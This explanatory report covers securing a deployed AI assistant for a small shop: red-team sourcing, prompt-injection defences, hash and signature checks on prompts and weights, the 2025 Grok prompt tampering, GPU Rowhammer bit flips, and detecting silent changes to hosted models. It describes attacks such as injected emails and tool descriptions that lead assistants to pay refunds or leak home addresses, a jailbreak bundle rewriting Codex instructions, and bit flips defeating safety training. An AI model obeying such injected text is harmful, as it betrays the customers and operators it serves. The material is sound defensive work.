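Bug bounties pay outsiders for each valid flaw they report, but there is little published evidence on what these programmes have found in AI systems. Failure First's *AI Safety Research Digest* (2026) welcomes a jailbreak bounty with an unusually precise winning condition: one prompt that works on five questions in a fresh chat. It also warns that the non-disclosure agreement could keep the findings from other researchers. Outsiders do find serious problems, whether or not anybody pays them. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt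 injection* (2026) describes an email attack on ChatGPT that outside researchers reported in 2025 and that worked 50% of the time in testing.

| Source | Main cost | Coverage | Example of what it found |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Automated search | Computing and setting up the simulator | Thousands of variations on goals that the tester chose | Attacks on every model that Kurakin and colleagues tested |
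| Specialists | Days of skilled work | Fewer attempts, but across the website, database and tools as well as the model | A way to exploit the PHP flaw, with help from AI tools |
| Competition | Prizes of $20,000 or $40,000 in the two contests described here, plus organisation and judging | Hundreds of people with different ideas, within the organisers' scenarios | Attacks on all 13 models in the Gray Swan contest |
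| Bug bounty | A payment per valid report, plus staff time to check all reports | Whatever outsiders decide to examine, which may be nothing | Little public evidence for AI systems |

The furniture shop would do well to add a small weekly automated search to the specialists' quarterly exercise. Running its own competition would cost too much, but it can try attacks published from other competitions. If it offers a bounty, it should give participants test accounts and define success exactly, for example as obtaining a planted discount code.

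The number of successes is a poor measure of a search. *AutoPI* (2026) recommends also counting the distinct techniques that worked. If 40 successful emails all pretend to come from a manager, the testers have found only one weakness. The next search should forbid that technique so that the attacker has to look for another.

### Matching published attacks to the system

The shop can use other people's discoveries at almost no cost, provided somebody reads them and can tell which ones apply. A notice about a software vulnerability usually includes a CVE number, which identifies the flaw in a public catalogue called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures. The notice lists the product, the affected versions and the first safe version, if a repair exists. Many notices also include a severity score from 0 to 10. The US cybersecurity agency CISA publishes a list of flaws that attackers have already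 exploited, and these deserve attention first.

A program can compare new notices with the component inventory every day. The inventory has to include the libraries that the shop's own libraries depend on, because the shop may be running a faulty one that no employee chose to install. Some Linux suppliers repair an old version without adopting the new version number, which causes false alarms. A faulty copy can also have the same version number as the safe one, as with PHP's reissued Windows packages, and then only the file's hash or the download date identifies the safe copy.

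After a match, an engineer checks whether the shop uses the faulty function and whether text or files from outsiders can reach it. If the engineer can't tell quickly, installing the fix and running the regression tests is safer than waiting for a definite answer.

Attacks on models rarely come with a list of affected versions. The shop can match them by what they need instead. OpenAI's account of its defences uses the terms "source", a way for an attacker to influence the system, and "sink", an ability that becomes dangerous in the wrong circumstances. The shop's sources include customers' emails and the courier's website, and its sinks include the refund tool. An employee who reads about an attack can look for the same combination:

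| Published finding | What the inventory shows | What the shop does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A flaw in PHP, with a repaired version | The website runs an affected version | Installs the repair that day and reruns the tests |
| Text in a calendar invitation makes another company's assistant send money | No calendar, but the assistant reads emails and pays refunds | Rewrites the attack as an email and tries it in staging |
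| A flaw in software that serves models | The model is hosted | Asks the provider whether it is affected |
| Instructions hidden in a photograph | Customers can't upload images | Files the attack in case that changes |

### Limiting the damage an attack can do

No number of failed attacks proves that an attack is impossible. Nasr and colleagues accept that their own method can show, at best, that a determined attacker failed. Some engineers conclude that money should go into systems where a successful attack can do little harm.

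Developers largely solved SQL injection by separating users' text from commands, and better detection of hostile text played little part. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) argue in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* that assistants need a similar change. In their view, ordinary code outside the model should decide which actions to allow, because models have no dependable boundary between instructions and data. They cite Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.5, where an adaptive attacker's success rate rose from 4.7% with one attempt to 63.0% with a hundred. Repeated attempts don't weaken a limit written into a refund tool's own code.

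*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) says that once an assistant has read untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger any harmful action. CaMeL, one of the best-known designs of this kind, uses two models. The first plans the steps as a short program, and the second reads untrusted material but can't change the plan (*Can CaMeLs Talk?*, 2026). If a customer asks where an order is, the plan contains only a lookup, so an email that demands a refund can't add a payment. Narisetty and colleagues report that CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an unprotected assistant, and that no attack of the kind it was designed to stop succeeded.

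Controls outside the model also held up better in adaptive tests. Ma and colleagues found five defences that stopped almost all the fixed attacks on GPT-4o-mini. Their search got past all but Progent, which checks each tool call against a set of rules. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine defence configurations by trying to extract secrets from a model. Every defence that relied on the model eventually failed, but no secrets leaked in 15,000 attacks when ordinary code checked each reply before sending it.

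The shop should therefore put its hard limits in place before it pays for an elaborate search, but such limits can also block legitimate work. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) point out in *AgentDyn* that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require an assistant to change its plan along the way. All 60 of their own open-ended tasks require this, and on those tasks CaMeL and Progent blocked much legitimate work. The shop faces the same problem, because a customer's email about a broken chair is untrusted text and also a legitimate reason for a refund. A rule that stops emails from ever leading to payments would be safe but would defeat the purpose of the tool.

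Designs can also fail when somebody builds them into a different system. *INFUSE* (2026) adapted two controls, one modelled on CaMeL and the other on Progent, for five models, and found no clear reduction in successful attacks in nine of the ten comparisons. *INFUSE* limits this conclusion to its own adaptations, but an operator who installs a published design is also adapting it, and needs to attack the result to find out whether it works.

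Few researchers have attacked these designs as hard as Nasr and colleagues attacked the 12 earlier defences. Narisetty and colleagues, whose company sells security tools, tested Progent on a small open model. Progent cut the success rate of fixed attacks from 25.8% to 4.2%, and their adaptive attack did no better, succeeding 2.6% of the time. They acknowledge that disguising the attack to get past Progent's rules may also have made the model less likely to obey it, so the low figure may reflect a weak attack.

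Testers can check the limits on the system's tools by assuming that an attacker already controls the model. In a staging copy, they replace the model with a short program that calls the available tools in the most harmful way it can. For example, the program might refund €100 on each of 200 orders overnight because the shop limited the size of each refund but not the daily total. The testers have then found a possible loss of €20,000 without having to invent a jailbreak, and the shop can add a daily limit. The search for new attacks can then concentrate on harms that such limits don't prevent, like small refunds for invented complaints or dangerous advice about a gas heater.

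## Checking files, prompts and settings against the approved version

In 2025, altered instructions three times reached users of Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X. xAI blamed the first change on an employee, the second on an unauthorised edit by an unnamed person, and the third on a faulty update. All three affected the system prompt, a piece of text that a program can compare with an approved copy in a fraction of a second.

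### Three altered prompts at xAI

In February, someone added a line to Grok's system prompt telling it to ignore sources that said Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Users spotted the line because xAI let them read the prompt, according to Nolan (2025), in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, said that an employee had made the change without asking anyone and the company reversed it once people pointed it out.

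The second change took effect at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May. Grok began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. These included questions about a baseball player's salary and how often HBO had renamed its streaming service, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist, sent Grok a photo from a dog show, asked "is this true?" and got an answer on the same topic. According to an Associated Press report carried by Newsday (2025), she concluded that somebody had hard-coded the response, because chatbots' answers normally vary and these kept making nearly identical points. Aric Toler, a New York Times reporter, first documented the behaviour, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025). xAI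 published its explanation nearly two days after the change.

IT-Online reproduces most of that statement. xAI said that the edit directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, and that whoever made it had circumvented the company's review process for prompt changes. It did not explain how, and it named no culprit, though the Associated Press attributes the edit to an employee. The company promised three measures:

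- It would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, so that the public could review every change.
- It would add checks to stop employees from changing the prompt without review.
- It would have a team on duty around the clock to respond to bad answers that automated systems miss.

Publishing the prompt helps only if Grok is using the published text, and a monitoring team cannot act until users have seen bad answers. xAI did not say whether the added checks would automatically compare the live prompt with an approved copy. An hourly comparison would have raised an alarm by about 4:15 a.m., no matter how the editor had bypassed the review.

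The third change came with a software update at about 11 p.m. on 7 July, which brought back old instructions that xAI had stopped using. Grok posted antisemitic replies and at one point called itself "MechaHitler", and the update stayed live for 16 hours. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI's account of how its engineers experimented with the instructions to find the lines responsible, one of which told Grok to reflect the tone of the post it was answering. With a copy of the approved prompt, the engineers could have listed the added lines at once, although they might still have needed experiments to learn which ones caused the replies. They would have had to compare the complete text that reached the model, because the old instructions came in through other code and the file in which developers normally edit the prompt may not have changed.

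Even if the prompt fully matches the approved version, other changes may have affected the system's behaviour. When The Decoder revisited the February case, it found that Grok's answers about Musk and Trump were still milder in April, although xAI said the prompt had not changed. The Decoder suspected fine-tuning or a change to how Grok selects words. Nobody outside xAI could check, because the company had published only the prompt.

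### Making the record

The furniture shop makes its record immediately after a security test that it accepts, while the tested system is still in place. Suppose that it runs its own model. The work has six steps:

1. An engineer lists every part of the running system, starting from the component inventory. The list should come from the servers themselves, since design documents often leave out a library or a setting that somebody added later.
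2. A program exports the parts that are not files, such as settings in a database, as plain text in a fixed order. Without a fixed order, the same settings could produce a different hash the next day.
3. The program computes a hash of each file and each export.
4. It writes the names and hashes into a list, and computes a hash of the list.
5. The person who accepted the test signs the list with a private key.
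6. The shop stores the signed list, with readable copies of the prompt and settings, where the people who can change the assistant cannot change the record.

The readable copies matter because a hash reveals only that something has changed. Engineers need the old text to find out what. (Passwords should stay out of these copies.)

SHA-256, a common hash algorithm, produces 64 characters for a file of any size. In this example the values are invented and cut to eight characters:

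| Part | Contents | Hash in June | Hash in October |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weights, first file | 70 GB of numbers | 4f0c91d2 | 4f0c91d2 |
| Weights, second file | 70 GB of numbers | b83e5a17 | b83e5a17 |
| System prompt | "Discuss only orders and products..." | 19d7c6f0 | 19d7c6f0 |
| Tool descriptions and limits | "Refund: returns money to the customer. Maximum: €100" | e2a45b38 | 70bd1fc9 |
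| Filter settings | "Block messages that score above 0.8" | 5c6f08ae | 5c6f08ae |
| The list of the five hashes above | | a91e3d74 | 0d52f8b6 |

By October somebody has added a zero to the refund limit. That one character completely changes the hash of the tool file, which changes the hash of the list. A program can therefore compare the last row first and check the others only if it differs. It has to compare all 64 characters of the hash, because the first eight have only about 4.3 billion possible combinations. That is few enough for an attacker to keep making trivial changes to a malicious file until the first eight characters of its hash match.

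The program should also report anything on the server that the list does not include. If it only checks that every file on the list is present and correct, an intruder can add a new file, such as an extra instruction that the software loads automatically, without causing a mismatch.

Many development teams already keep their prompts and code in Git, which hashes every version. These hashes can verify what is in the repository, but the assistant may be using something else if an administrator edited the server directly or a release failed halfway. The shop therefore needs to hash what the assistant is actually using.

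An employee who can edit both the prompt and the record can change the prompt and then edit the record to match. The shop should therefore keep the record in a separate account that its developers can read but not edit, on storage where no one can overwrite old entries. The checking program should be kept there too, since an intruder could otherwise replace it with one that always reports a match. Unauthorised changes can come from employees, intruders, suppliers, faulty updates and AI agents with write access to the system.

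### A common format for signing models

A digital signature uses a pair of keys. The signer keeps the private key secret and uses it to compute a signature from the list. Anyone with the matching public key can then check that the signature belongs to that list and that nobody has altered the list since it was signed.

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, has published a standard format for such lists. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a signature file that contains the name and hash of every file in a bundle and one signature over the whole list. The bundle can include weights, configuration files, datasets and the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens. The signature is a separate file, so signing does not alter the model. The furniture shop could put exports of its prompt,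 tool descriptions and filter settings in the same folder as the weights and sign the whole folder.

The format works with several kinds of key. A company can use a bare key pair, a certificate that it issues to itself, or certificates from an authority that vouches for the signer's identity. It can also use Sigstore, a free signing service that removes the need to look after a long-lived private key. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* explains the procedure:

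1. The engineer, or the program that trains the model, proves its identity to Sigstore by logging in through an identity provider.
2. Sigstore issues a certificate for that identity, valid just long enough to sign one model.
3. The signing program signs the model and enters the signature and certificate in a log.
4. Anyone who later downloads the model can check the signature, the identity and the log entry, even though the certificate has expired.

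The log is meant to expose a rogue insider who signs a model in the company's name, but it works only if somebody at the company reads it and recognises an entry that should not exist.

IBM's instructions for verifying its Granite models tell the user to run one command that specifies the expected signer (an IBM email address) and the service that confirmed the signer's identity. Without a specified signer, the command would prove only that somebody had signed the files, and that could be an attacker. The command skips two items used by Git, so it would not detect changes to them. Skipping a few housekeeping files is reasonable, but an operator should know which ones the check skips and make sure the assistant never loads anything from them.

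Adoption of model signing is at an early stage. IBM calls its model signing experimental and warns that it may change in incompatible ways. HiddenLayer, a security company that helped write the specification, says NVIDIA's and Kaggle's model catalogues are adopting it. An operator that downloads an unsigned model can still record and sign its hashes itself, which protects the model from then on.

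### What a valid signature proves

If verification succeeds, the operator knows that someone holding a particular key or logged in under a particular name approved these exact files, and that the files have not changed since. That is enough to detect an edited prompt or a replaced weights file.

A valid signature does not show that the files are safe or current. A developer can sign a badly written prompt, and files that were backdoored before approval will still pass the signature check. Suppose the shop replaced its March prompt because the shopkeeper story got past it. An intruder could put the March prompt back with its March signature, and a check of signatures alone would accept it. The record therefore needs to state which version is in force, and the checking program has to reject every other version, including those the shop once approved.

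The signature also covers only the files on the list. If the refund limit is stored in a database that nobody exported, checking the signature will not reveal a change to it.

### Checking at loading and on a schedule

The software that serves the model should check the files each time it starts and refuse to load any that do not match. The two weights files in the example take up 140 GB, the size of a model with 70 billion weights at two bytes each. At a reading speed of 1 GB per second, hashing them takes under two and a half minutes. The software should hash the same data it loads, because if it checks a file and then reopens it, an intruder has a short time to swap the file.

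A server may run for weeks without restarting, while the assistant fetches its prompt, tool descriptions and settings afresh for every conversation. These parts need scheduled checks. If an intruder makes a change at a random moment and reverses it in less time than the interval between checks, the chance of catching it is the time the change lasts divided by that interval. An hourly check has a one-in-six chance of catching a change that lasts ten minutes. A daily check would have had a two-in-three chance of catching Grok's 16-hour fault while it was live, and an hourly check would certainly have caught it.

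The shop can close this gap for the prompt by logging a hash of it with every conversation, which takes far less than a millisecond. The date and the customer's name change each time, so the software should compute the hash before inserting them. If an intruder changes the prompt and restores it ten minutes later, the conversations from those ten minutes will be logged with the wrong hash, unless the intruder can edit the log.

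The checking program should read the settings in force from the running software, because one setting can override another. For example, the configuration file may still give the refund limit as €100 while a value set on the server raises it to €1,000. For the most important limits, a direct test is even better. A test customer can request a refund of €101 every night, and the refund tool should refuse it.

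The list of settings should also include everyone who can edit the system. An unexpected new administrator may appear there before any prompt is changed, which gives the shop an early warning. The list should also record whether the filters and logs are switched on, since an intruder may want to disable them first.

Authorised changes will also cause mismatches and set off alarms. The shop can avoid these alarms by signing a new record after testing a change, and releasing the change and the record together. If developers often make urgent edits without a new record, employees will get used to dismissing the alarm, and an intruder's edit will look like another authorised change that hasn't been recorded yet.

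### Parts that have no fixed contents

Some organisations keep their prompts in a database so that staff can edit them without releasing new software. McKinsey did this with its assistant Lilli, and CodeWall found that an intruder could have rewritten the prompts. Checking the files on the server would not have detected the change. The checking program has to read the prompt from the database, as the assistant does, through a read-only account. In a stricter design, the assistant also rejects any prompt without a valid signature. Staff can then no longer make instant edits, but an intruder would need more than write access to the database to change the assistant's instructions.

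Help pages are harder to check because they are supposed to change. If the support department edits ten pages a day, a comparison with June's hashes produces ten false alarms a day. The shop can instead keep a history of every page, compare each new version with the edits that named employees have approved, and treat any change without a matching approval as suspicious. Customers' emails can't have an approved version, so the shop can check only the surrounding controls, such as the filter that reads incoming mail and the limits on what the assistant may do after reading them.

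An outside supplier may control a tool's description. For example, the courier might provide a parcel-tracking tool whose description the assistant downloads at the start of each conversation. The model treats this text as guidance on when and how to use the tool. If the courier, or someone who has broken into its server, adds a sentence telling the model to include the customer's home address in every request, the assistant may obey even though no file at the shop has changed. The shop should save the description at approval, compare each download with the saved copy and use the tool only if they match. This check does not detect changes to what the tool does with the data if the description stays the same.

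Instruction files on the operator's own machines need the same checks as program code. *Hidden AI instructions could create a new enterprise security risk* (Drimel, 2026) describes Haiou, a bundle that people install to jailbreak OpenAI's programming agent Codex. Researchers at the security firm Check Point found that it also permanently rewrites the agent's trusted instructions so that the agent advertises another company's service. The change consists of ordinary language and configuration files, so a scanner that looks only for malicious programs could easily miss it. Comparing file hashes with those of the approved version would reveal the change, provided that the list of files to check includes the altered ones.

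### A stolen signing key

A thief with the shop's private key can alter the prompt, sign a new list and pass every check. If researchers broke the signature algorithm, attackers could do the same without the key. The signature would look normal in either case, so the shop needs a separate record of what it has signed. The simplest is a log of approvals kept by someone other than the signer. A signature dated 3 October with no approval logged that day is a reason to investigate.

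Sigstore's short-lived certificates reduce the risk from a stolen signing key, because the key is of little use after a few minutes. An attacker who takes over the engineer's login can still request a new certificate, although the log would still contain the false signature. The shop can also require two people to sign each record, or keep the key in a device that signs lists but never releases the key.

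### Tampering in memory

All these checks examine stored files, but a model runs from a copy of its weights in the memory of a graphics processor (GPU). If somebody alters that copy, the file and its hash stay the same.

Rowhammer is an attack that changes data in memory without permission to write to it. Memory chips hold each bit as a small electrical charge in a cell, and the cells lie in rows. Reading one row over and over makes charge leak from neighbouring rows until a bit there flips from 0 to 1 or 1 to 0. An attacker who can run an ordinary program on a GPU shared with another customer may therefore be able to change that customer's data.

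*GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) demonstrated the first such attack on NVIDIA GPUs. With error correction switched off, the researchers produced eight bit flips in four sections of memory on an RTX A6000 workstation card. They used four of these flips, one at a time, against image-recognition models that shared the card. Two did almost no harm, but either of the other two cut one model's accuracy from 80% to below 0.1%, which is no better than guessing among its 1,000 categories.

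The harm depends on which bit flips. The models stored each weight as a 16-bit number, with five bits for the exponent, which sets the power of two that multiplies the rest. Flipping the highest exponent bit from 0 to 1 multiplies the weight by 2¹⁶, or 65,536, so a weight of 0.01 becomes about 655. One weight that large can dominate the calculations that use it. The two harmless flips changed bits after the exponent, which altered the weight only slightly.

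Anyone would notice an assistant that had stopped making sense, so a subtler attack is more worrying. Research on language models suggests that one is possible. *TFL* (2026) summarises earlier work in which fewer than 25 chosen bit flips got past a model's safety training, and cites *SBFA* (2025) for an attack that cripples a language model with a single flip. *Analyzing Single-Bit Flips on LLMs and Their Backbone-Matched VLMs* (2026) found that a fall in accuracy does not capture all the effects of a flip, since some less damaging flips made models produce blank space or new lines unusually often. It also notes that one flip may be easier to achieve on real hardware than several. An attacker who needs to flip 25 particular bits out of more than a trillion has a much harder task than one who only wants to break the model.

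The Hacker News' *New GPUThor Rowhammer Defeats ECC on NVIDIA RTX A6000* (2026) reports that NVIDIA recommended switching on error correction (ECC) in July 2025. This feature stores extra bits with the data so that the graphics card can repair one flipped bit in each small block and detect two. It slowed machine-learning programs by 3% to 10% in the GPUHammer tests. About a year after NVIDIA's recommendation, the GPUThor attack defeated error correction on the RTX A6000.

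Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *GPUThor*, then showed that a stronger attack could defeat it. Memory chips are designed to detect rows that a program reads unusually often and refresh the neighbouring rows. Earlier attacks evaded this by reading many decoy rows as often as the important ones, which wasted much of the available time. GPUThor reads the important rows far more often than the decoys. With error correction off, it produced about 114,000 bit flips per gigabyte on the A6000, compared with 16 to 758 for four earlier attacks. Across the four card models that the researchers tested, the figure ranged from 72,000 to 377,000.

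With so many flips, some fall in the same block. The researchers found 387 blocks with two flipped bits, which error correction can detect but not repair, and two blocks with three, which it can treat as a smaller error and repair wrongly. On an A6000 with error correction on, the attack caused an uncorrectable error about once an hour, and each error stopped all work on the card until it was reset. After about four days of preparation, the researchers could also take full control of the computer containing the card in under two minutes.

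An intruder with that much control can alter the prompt, the settings and any checking program on the machine, and can make the machine report false hashes to a checker elsewhere. Hardware attestation is meant for this situation. It is a signed report from the machine on what it is running, and the signing key is inside a chip where ordinary software cannot read it. The process works roughly as follows:

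1. As the machine starts, each piece of software hashes the next one before running it and stores the result in protected hardware, where later software can add entries but not erase them.
2. The checker sends the machine a new random number.
3. The chip signs a report that contains the stored hashes and the random number.
4. The checker verifies the signature with the manufacturer's certificate and compares the hashes with the approved version.

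The random number prevents an intruder from sending a report made before the break-in. The operator still has to trust the chip's manufacturer, and the report covers the weights and prompt only if the software on the machine hashes them as well. Attestation also normally describes what the machine loaded, so the report will still match if an attacker flips a bit afterwards.

Keeping strangers off the card is therefore more useful against bit flips. NVIDIA's confidential computing mode reserves whole GPUs for one customer. Lin, Qu and Saileshwar expected this to block their attack on other customers' data, but left testing such systems to later work. OSG (2026), a consortium that pools computers for research, warns that a driver update alone does not fully solve the problem. It tells administrators to deal first with shared machines and those on which users can run any program. It also recommends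 checking that error correction and the IOMMU, a hardware unit that limits which parts of main memory a GPU can reach, are both on. The shop can add both settings to its approved version. A cloud customer may not be able to turn on error correction. The GPUThor researchers rented three of their four card models from a provider that did not let them do so.

Administrators can watch the card's count of corrected errors, because a sudden rise may mean that somebody is hammering the memory. Lin and colleagues warn that this counter becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors. Administrators can also reload the weights from the verified file every night, which removes any flipped bits, so an unnoticed flip affects the model for at most a day. Alternatively, they can hash the weights in memory just after a verified load and again later to check for changes.

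These precautions should not take priority over the checks on prompts and settings. The attacks work only on some hardware. The GPUThor researchers saw no bit flips on the cards they tested with other types of memory, or on newer cards with the same type as the vulnerable ones. In *New Rowhammer attack can grant kernel-level control on Nvidia workstation GPUs*, an article on an earlier attack, Sims notes that nobody had reported real attackers using Rowhammer. By contrast, changing Grok's instructions took only a text edit.

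## Detecting changes in a model that can be reached only through an API

If the furniture shop uses a hosted model, it cannot hash the weights, and the model may change while its name stays the same. The AI Downside's *DeepSeek Is Retiring V4 Pro and Routing You to Flash* (2026), a blog post from 10 September, reported that the Chinese developer DeepSeek would soon answer every request for its V4 Pro model with the smaller, cheaper V4.1 Flash. Customers' code would keep working, so a shop that missed the announcement could go on relying on security tests of a model it no longer used.

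The shop can watch for unannounced changes by sending the same requests at regular intervals and comparing the answers with those it recorded at approval. The comparison has to be statistical, because a hosted model's answers vary even when nobody has changed anything.

### Why identical requests get different answers

Much of the variation is deliberate. At each position in an answer, the model gives every possible token a score z, and the serving software turns the scores into probabilities and draws one token at random:

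probability of token i = e^(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ/T),

where T is the temperature. If "sofa" has a 60% probability and "couch" 40% at a temperature of 1, lowering the temperature to 0.5 raises "sofa" to about 69%. At 0 the software always takes the token with the highest score.

Answers to the same prompt at temperature 0 should be identical, but they often differ. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes a test in which engineers asked the open model Qwen3-235B about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times, in the same words and at temperature 0, and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses matched for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave his birthplace as Queens, New York, and the other eight as New York City.

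The cause is rounding. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order of additions can change the result. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 still gives 1,000. Adding the two fours first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010.

A server processes several customers' requests together in a batch, and its chips divide up the additions differently for large and small batches. The batch size depends on how busy the server is, so other customers' requests can slightly alter the scores for the shop's request. Different chips or software versions can also alter the scores. If two tokens have almost equal scores, a tiny change can reverse their order, and the rest of the answer then continues from a different token.

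When the engineers forced the additions into the same order for every batch size, all 1,000 answers matched. This made the server slower; in a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 answers took 42 seconds instead of 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports similar results for SGLang, a program for serving models. In 50 trials, its normal mode produced up to 18 different outputs for prompts of one length, while its deterministic mode always produced one. An organisation that runs its own model can switch on such a mode and compare the exact text of the answers, but customers of a hosted model seldom have that option.

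### Tracking log probabilities

Some APIs return the log probabilities of the likeliest tokens along with each answer. These values describe the model's preferences before the random draw, so they are free of the deliberate randomness and vary only because of rounding. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, use them to detect changes:

1. The tester sends a one-token prompt, the letter "x", and asks for one token of output with the log probabilities of the likeliest candidates. APIs that support this return between 5 and 20 of them.
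2. The tester repeats the request, for example ten times, to make a reference set, and later collects a second set in the same way.
3. For each token, a program averages the log probability within each set. If a token is missing from a reply, the program uses the lowest value in that reply, because the token's true value cannot be higher.
4. The program takes the absolute difference between the two averages for each token, and then the mean of these differences.

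With n tokens, and averages aᵢ in the reference set and bᵢ in the new one, the result is

S = (1/n) × Σ |aᵢ − bᵢ|.

Suppose the shop sends three requests in June and three in October, and only three tokens appear in the replies:

| Token | June | June average | October | October average | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "It" | −0.50, −0.52, −0.48 | −0.50 | −0.60, −0.63, −0.63 | −0.62 | 0.12 |
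| "The" | −1.60, −1.58, −1.62 | −1.60 | −1.42, −1.38, −1.40 | −1.40 | 0.20 |
| "X" | −2.40, −2.45, −2.35 | −2.40 | −2.31, −2.26, −2.33 | −2.30 | 0.10 |

S is (0.12 + 0.20 + 0.10) / 3 = 0.14. The program runs a permutation test to check whether chance could explain a value this large. It ignores the dates, splits the six replies into two groups of three and calculates S again. If nothing has changed between June and October, the real split should look like any other. Of the 20 possible splits, only the real one and the same split with the groups swapped give a value as high as 0.14. The p-value, which is the share of splits with an S at least as high as the real one, is 2/20, or 10%.

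That is weak evidence, even though the figures look clearly different, because three requests per set can never give a p-value below 10%. With ten requests per set, there are 184,756 ways to split the results, and the p-value can fall to about 0.001%. A program normally tries a random selection of these splits.

The letter "x" is unrelated to furniture or refunds, but fine-tuning typically changes all of a model's weights and so affects unrelated answers too. The method might therefore detect a backdoor added by fine-tuning after approval, even if no tester types the trigger. Longer prompts improved detection by only about one percentage point.

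Chauvin and colleagues tested the method on 290 altered versions of five small open models. They had made these versions by fine-tuning the models, removing weights or adding random noise. They measured detection by the ROC AUC, the probability that comparing an altered model with the original gives a higher test value than comparing the original with itself. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1.

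| Method | What it compares | ROC AUC (95% interval) | Yearly cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Log-probability tracking | Log probabilities for one token | 0.915 (0.864–0.958) | $0.14 |
| Multiple-choice test | Accuracy on 100 algebra questions | 0.878 (0.802–0.944) | $332 |
| Model equality testing | The text of answers to 25 prompts | 0.670 (0.612–0.731) | $146 |

The intervals for the top two methods overlap, so the cost difference is much better established than the difference in accuracy. The costs assume GPT-4.1's prices and one sample of each prompt per hour, but each test in the experiment used ten. Collecting ten new samples every hour would cost about $1.40 a year for log-probability tracking and over $3,000 a year for the algebra questions.

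The new method was also far more sensitive to some changes. It reliably detected the removal of about one weight in a thousand, whether the weights were chosen at random or by size. For the algebra questions to reliably detect the change, one weight in 16 had to be removed, and for model equality testing, half.

### Thirty-seven suspected changes

The researchers then sent one request an hour to each of 189 endpoints for more than four months. Each endpoint was one provider's version of one model. They compared each set of 24 replies with the previous 24. Because they had no independent record of when the models had changed, they set a strict alarm rule that required S to exceed its recent average by at least 12 standard deviations and to be above 1.0. An S of 1.0 corresponds to a typical token becoming about 2.7 times more or less likely.

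Over a combined 42.8 years of observation, they found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. Rates differed widely between providers, with nine suspected changes on Fireworks' 14 endpoints and none on OpenAI's 19. Thirty-four of the 37 affected models with published weights, which customers might expect to be the most stable.

No provider confirmed any of the changes. When the researchers asked about some of the earlier ones, xAI and Fireworks did not reply. Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details, though Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. The method can't distinguish a new model from new hardware or a software update. On one endpoint run by Chutes, the text of the tokens changed but their probabilities did not, probably because somebody had made a superficial change to the tokenizer.

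The strict rule makes the 37 more credible, but it must also have excluded smaller changes. So although the method could detect a single step of fine-tuning in the laboratory, the field study may have missed a change that small.

Many customers can't use the method because their endpoints don't return log probabilities. On OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers' models, only 164 of the 710 endpoints that the researchers could reach returned them.

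### Tests that need only text

Without log probabilities, a tester can compare the answers themselves. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, collected about ten answers to each of 25 prompts from a trusted copy of a model and from the API under test. Their program lines up two answers to the same prompt and counts the positions at which they have the same token. It calculates

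average matches within the reference set + average matches within the new set − 2 × average matches between the sets.

If two reference answers agree at 30 of 50 positions on average, and so do two new answers, but a reference answer and a new one agree at only 22, the result is 30 + 30 − (2 × 22) = 16. This result should be close to zero if nothing has changed. A permutation test shows whether the difference could be due to chance.

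Gao and colleagues' test compares an API's answers with those from a trusted copy of the model. At a 5% false-alarm rate, it had a median power of 77.4% to detect alterations such as storing the weights at lower precision or watermarking the text. It was much weaker at telling 16-bit weights from the 32-bit originals. In summer 2024 they applied it to 31 commercial endpoints for Meta's Llama models and found that 11 gave outputs that differed from those of Meta's published weights. Each check cost less than $1. An operator without a trusted copy can instead use answers it saved from the same API at approval, which shows whether the model has changed since then but not whether it was the right model at approval.

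Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, found a cheaper way to detect changes that uses the rounding differences that make other comparisons harder. They look for border inputs, which are prompts where two or more tokens are tied or almost tied for most likely first token. At temperature 0, rounding decides which of these tokens the model returns, so the answer varies between requests. A small change to the weights usually breaks the tie, and the model then returns the same token every time.

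To find border inputs, a program sends many very short prompts three times each and keeps those that get more than one answer. It then samples each of these 50 times for reference. A later check needs only three samples from each of five prompts. If a prompt has two equally likely answers, its three samples agree by chance a quarter of the time. The chance of this happening for all five prompts is (1/4)⁵, or about 0.1%, so three matching answers from every prompt are strong evidence that something has changed.

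On a similar set of altered models, this method had an ROC AUC of 0.9, with hourly checks costing $2.20 a year. A version of model equality testing at temperature 0 cost $67 a year and reached 0.88. The researchers found border inputs on up to 78% of 131 commercial endpoints. The method failed on two endpoints that hide the model's reasoning, because the tester never sees the first token.

They also checked 53 endpoints once a day for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. Together AI's public changelog confirms one of them, recording that on 29 January the provider redirected requests for Mistral-7B to a different model with 14 billion parameters. The tracking detected this replacement without access to the changelog.

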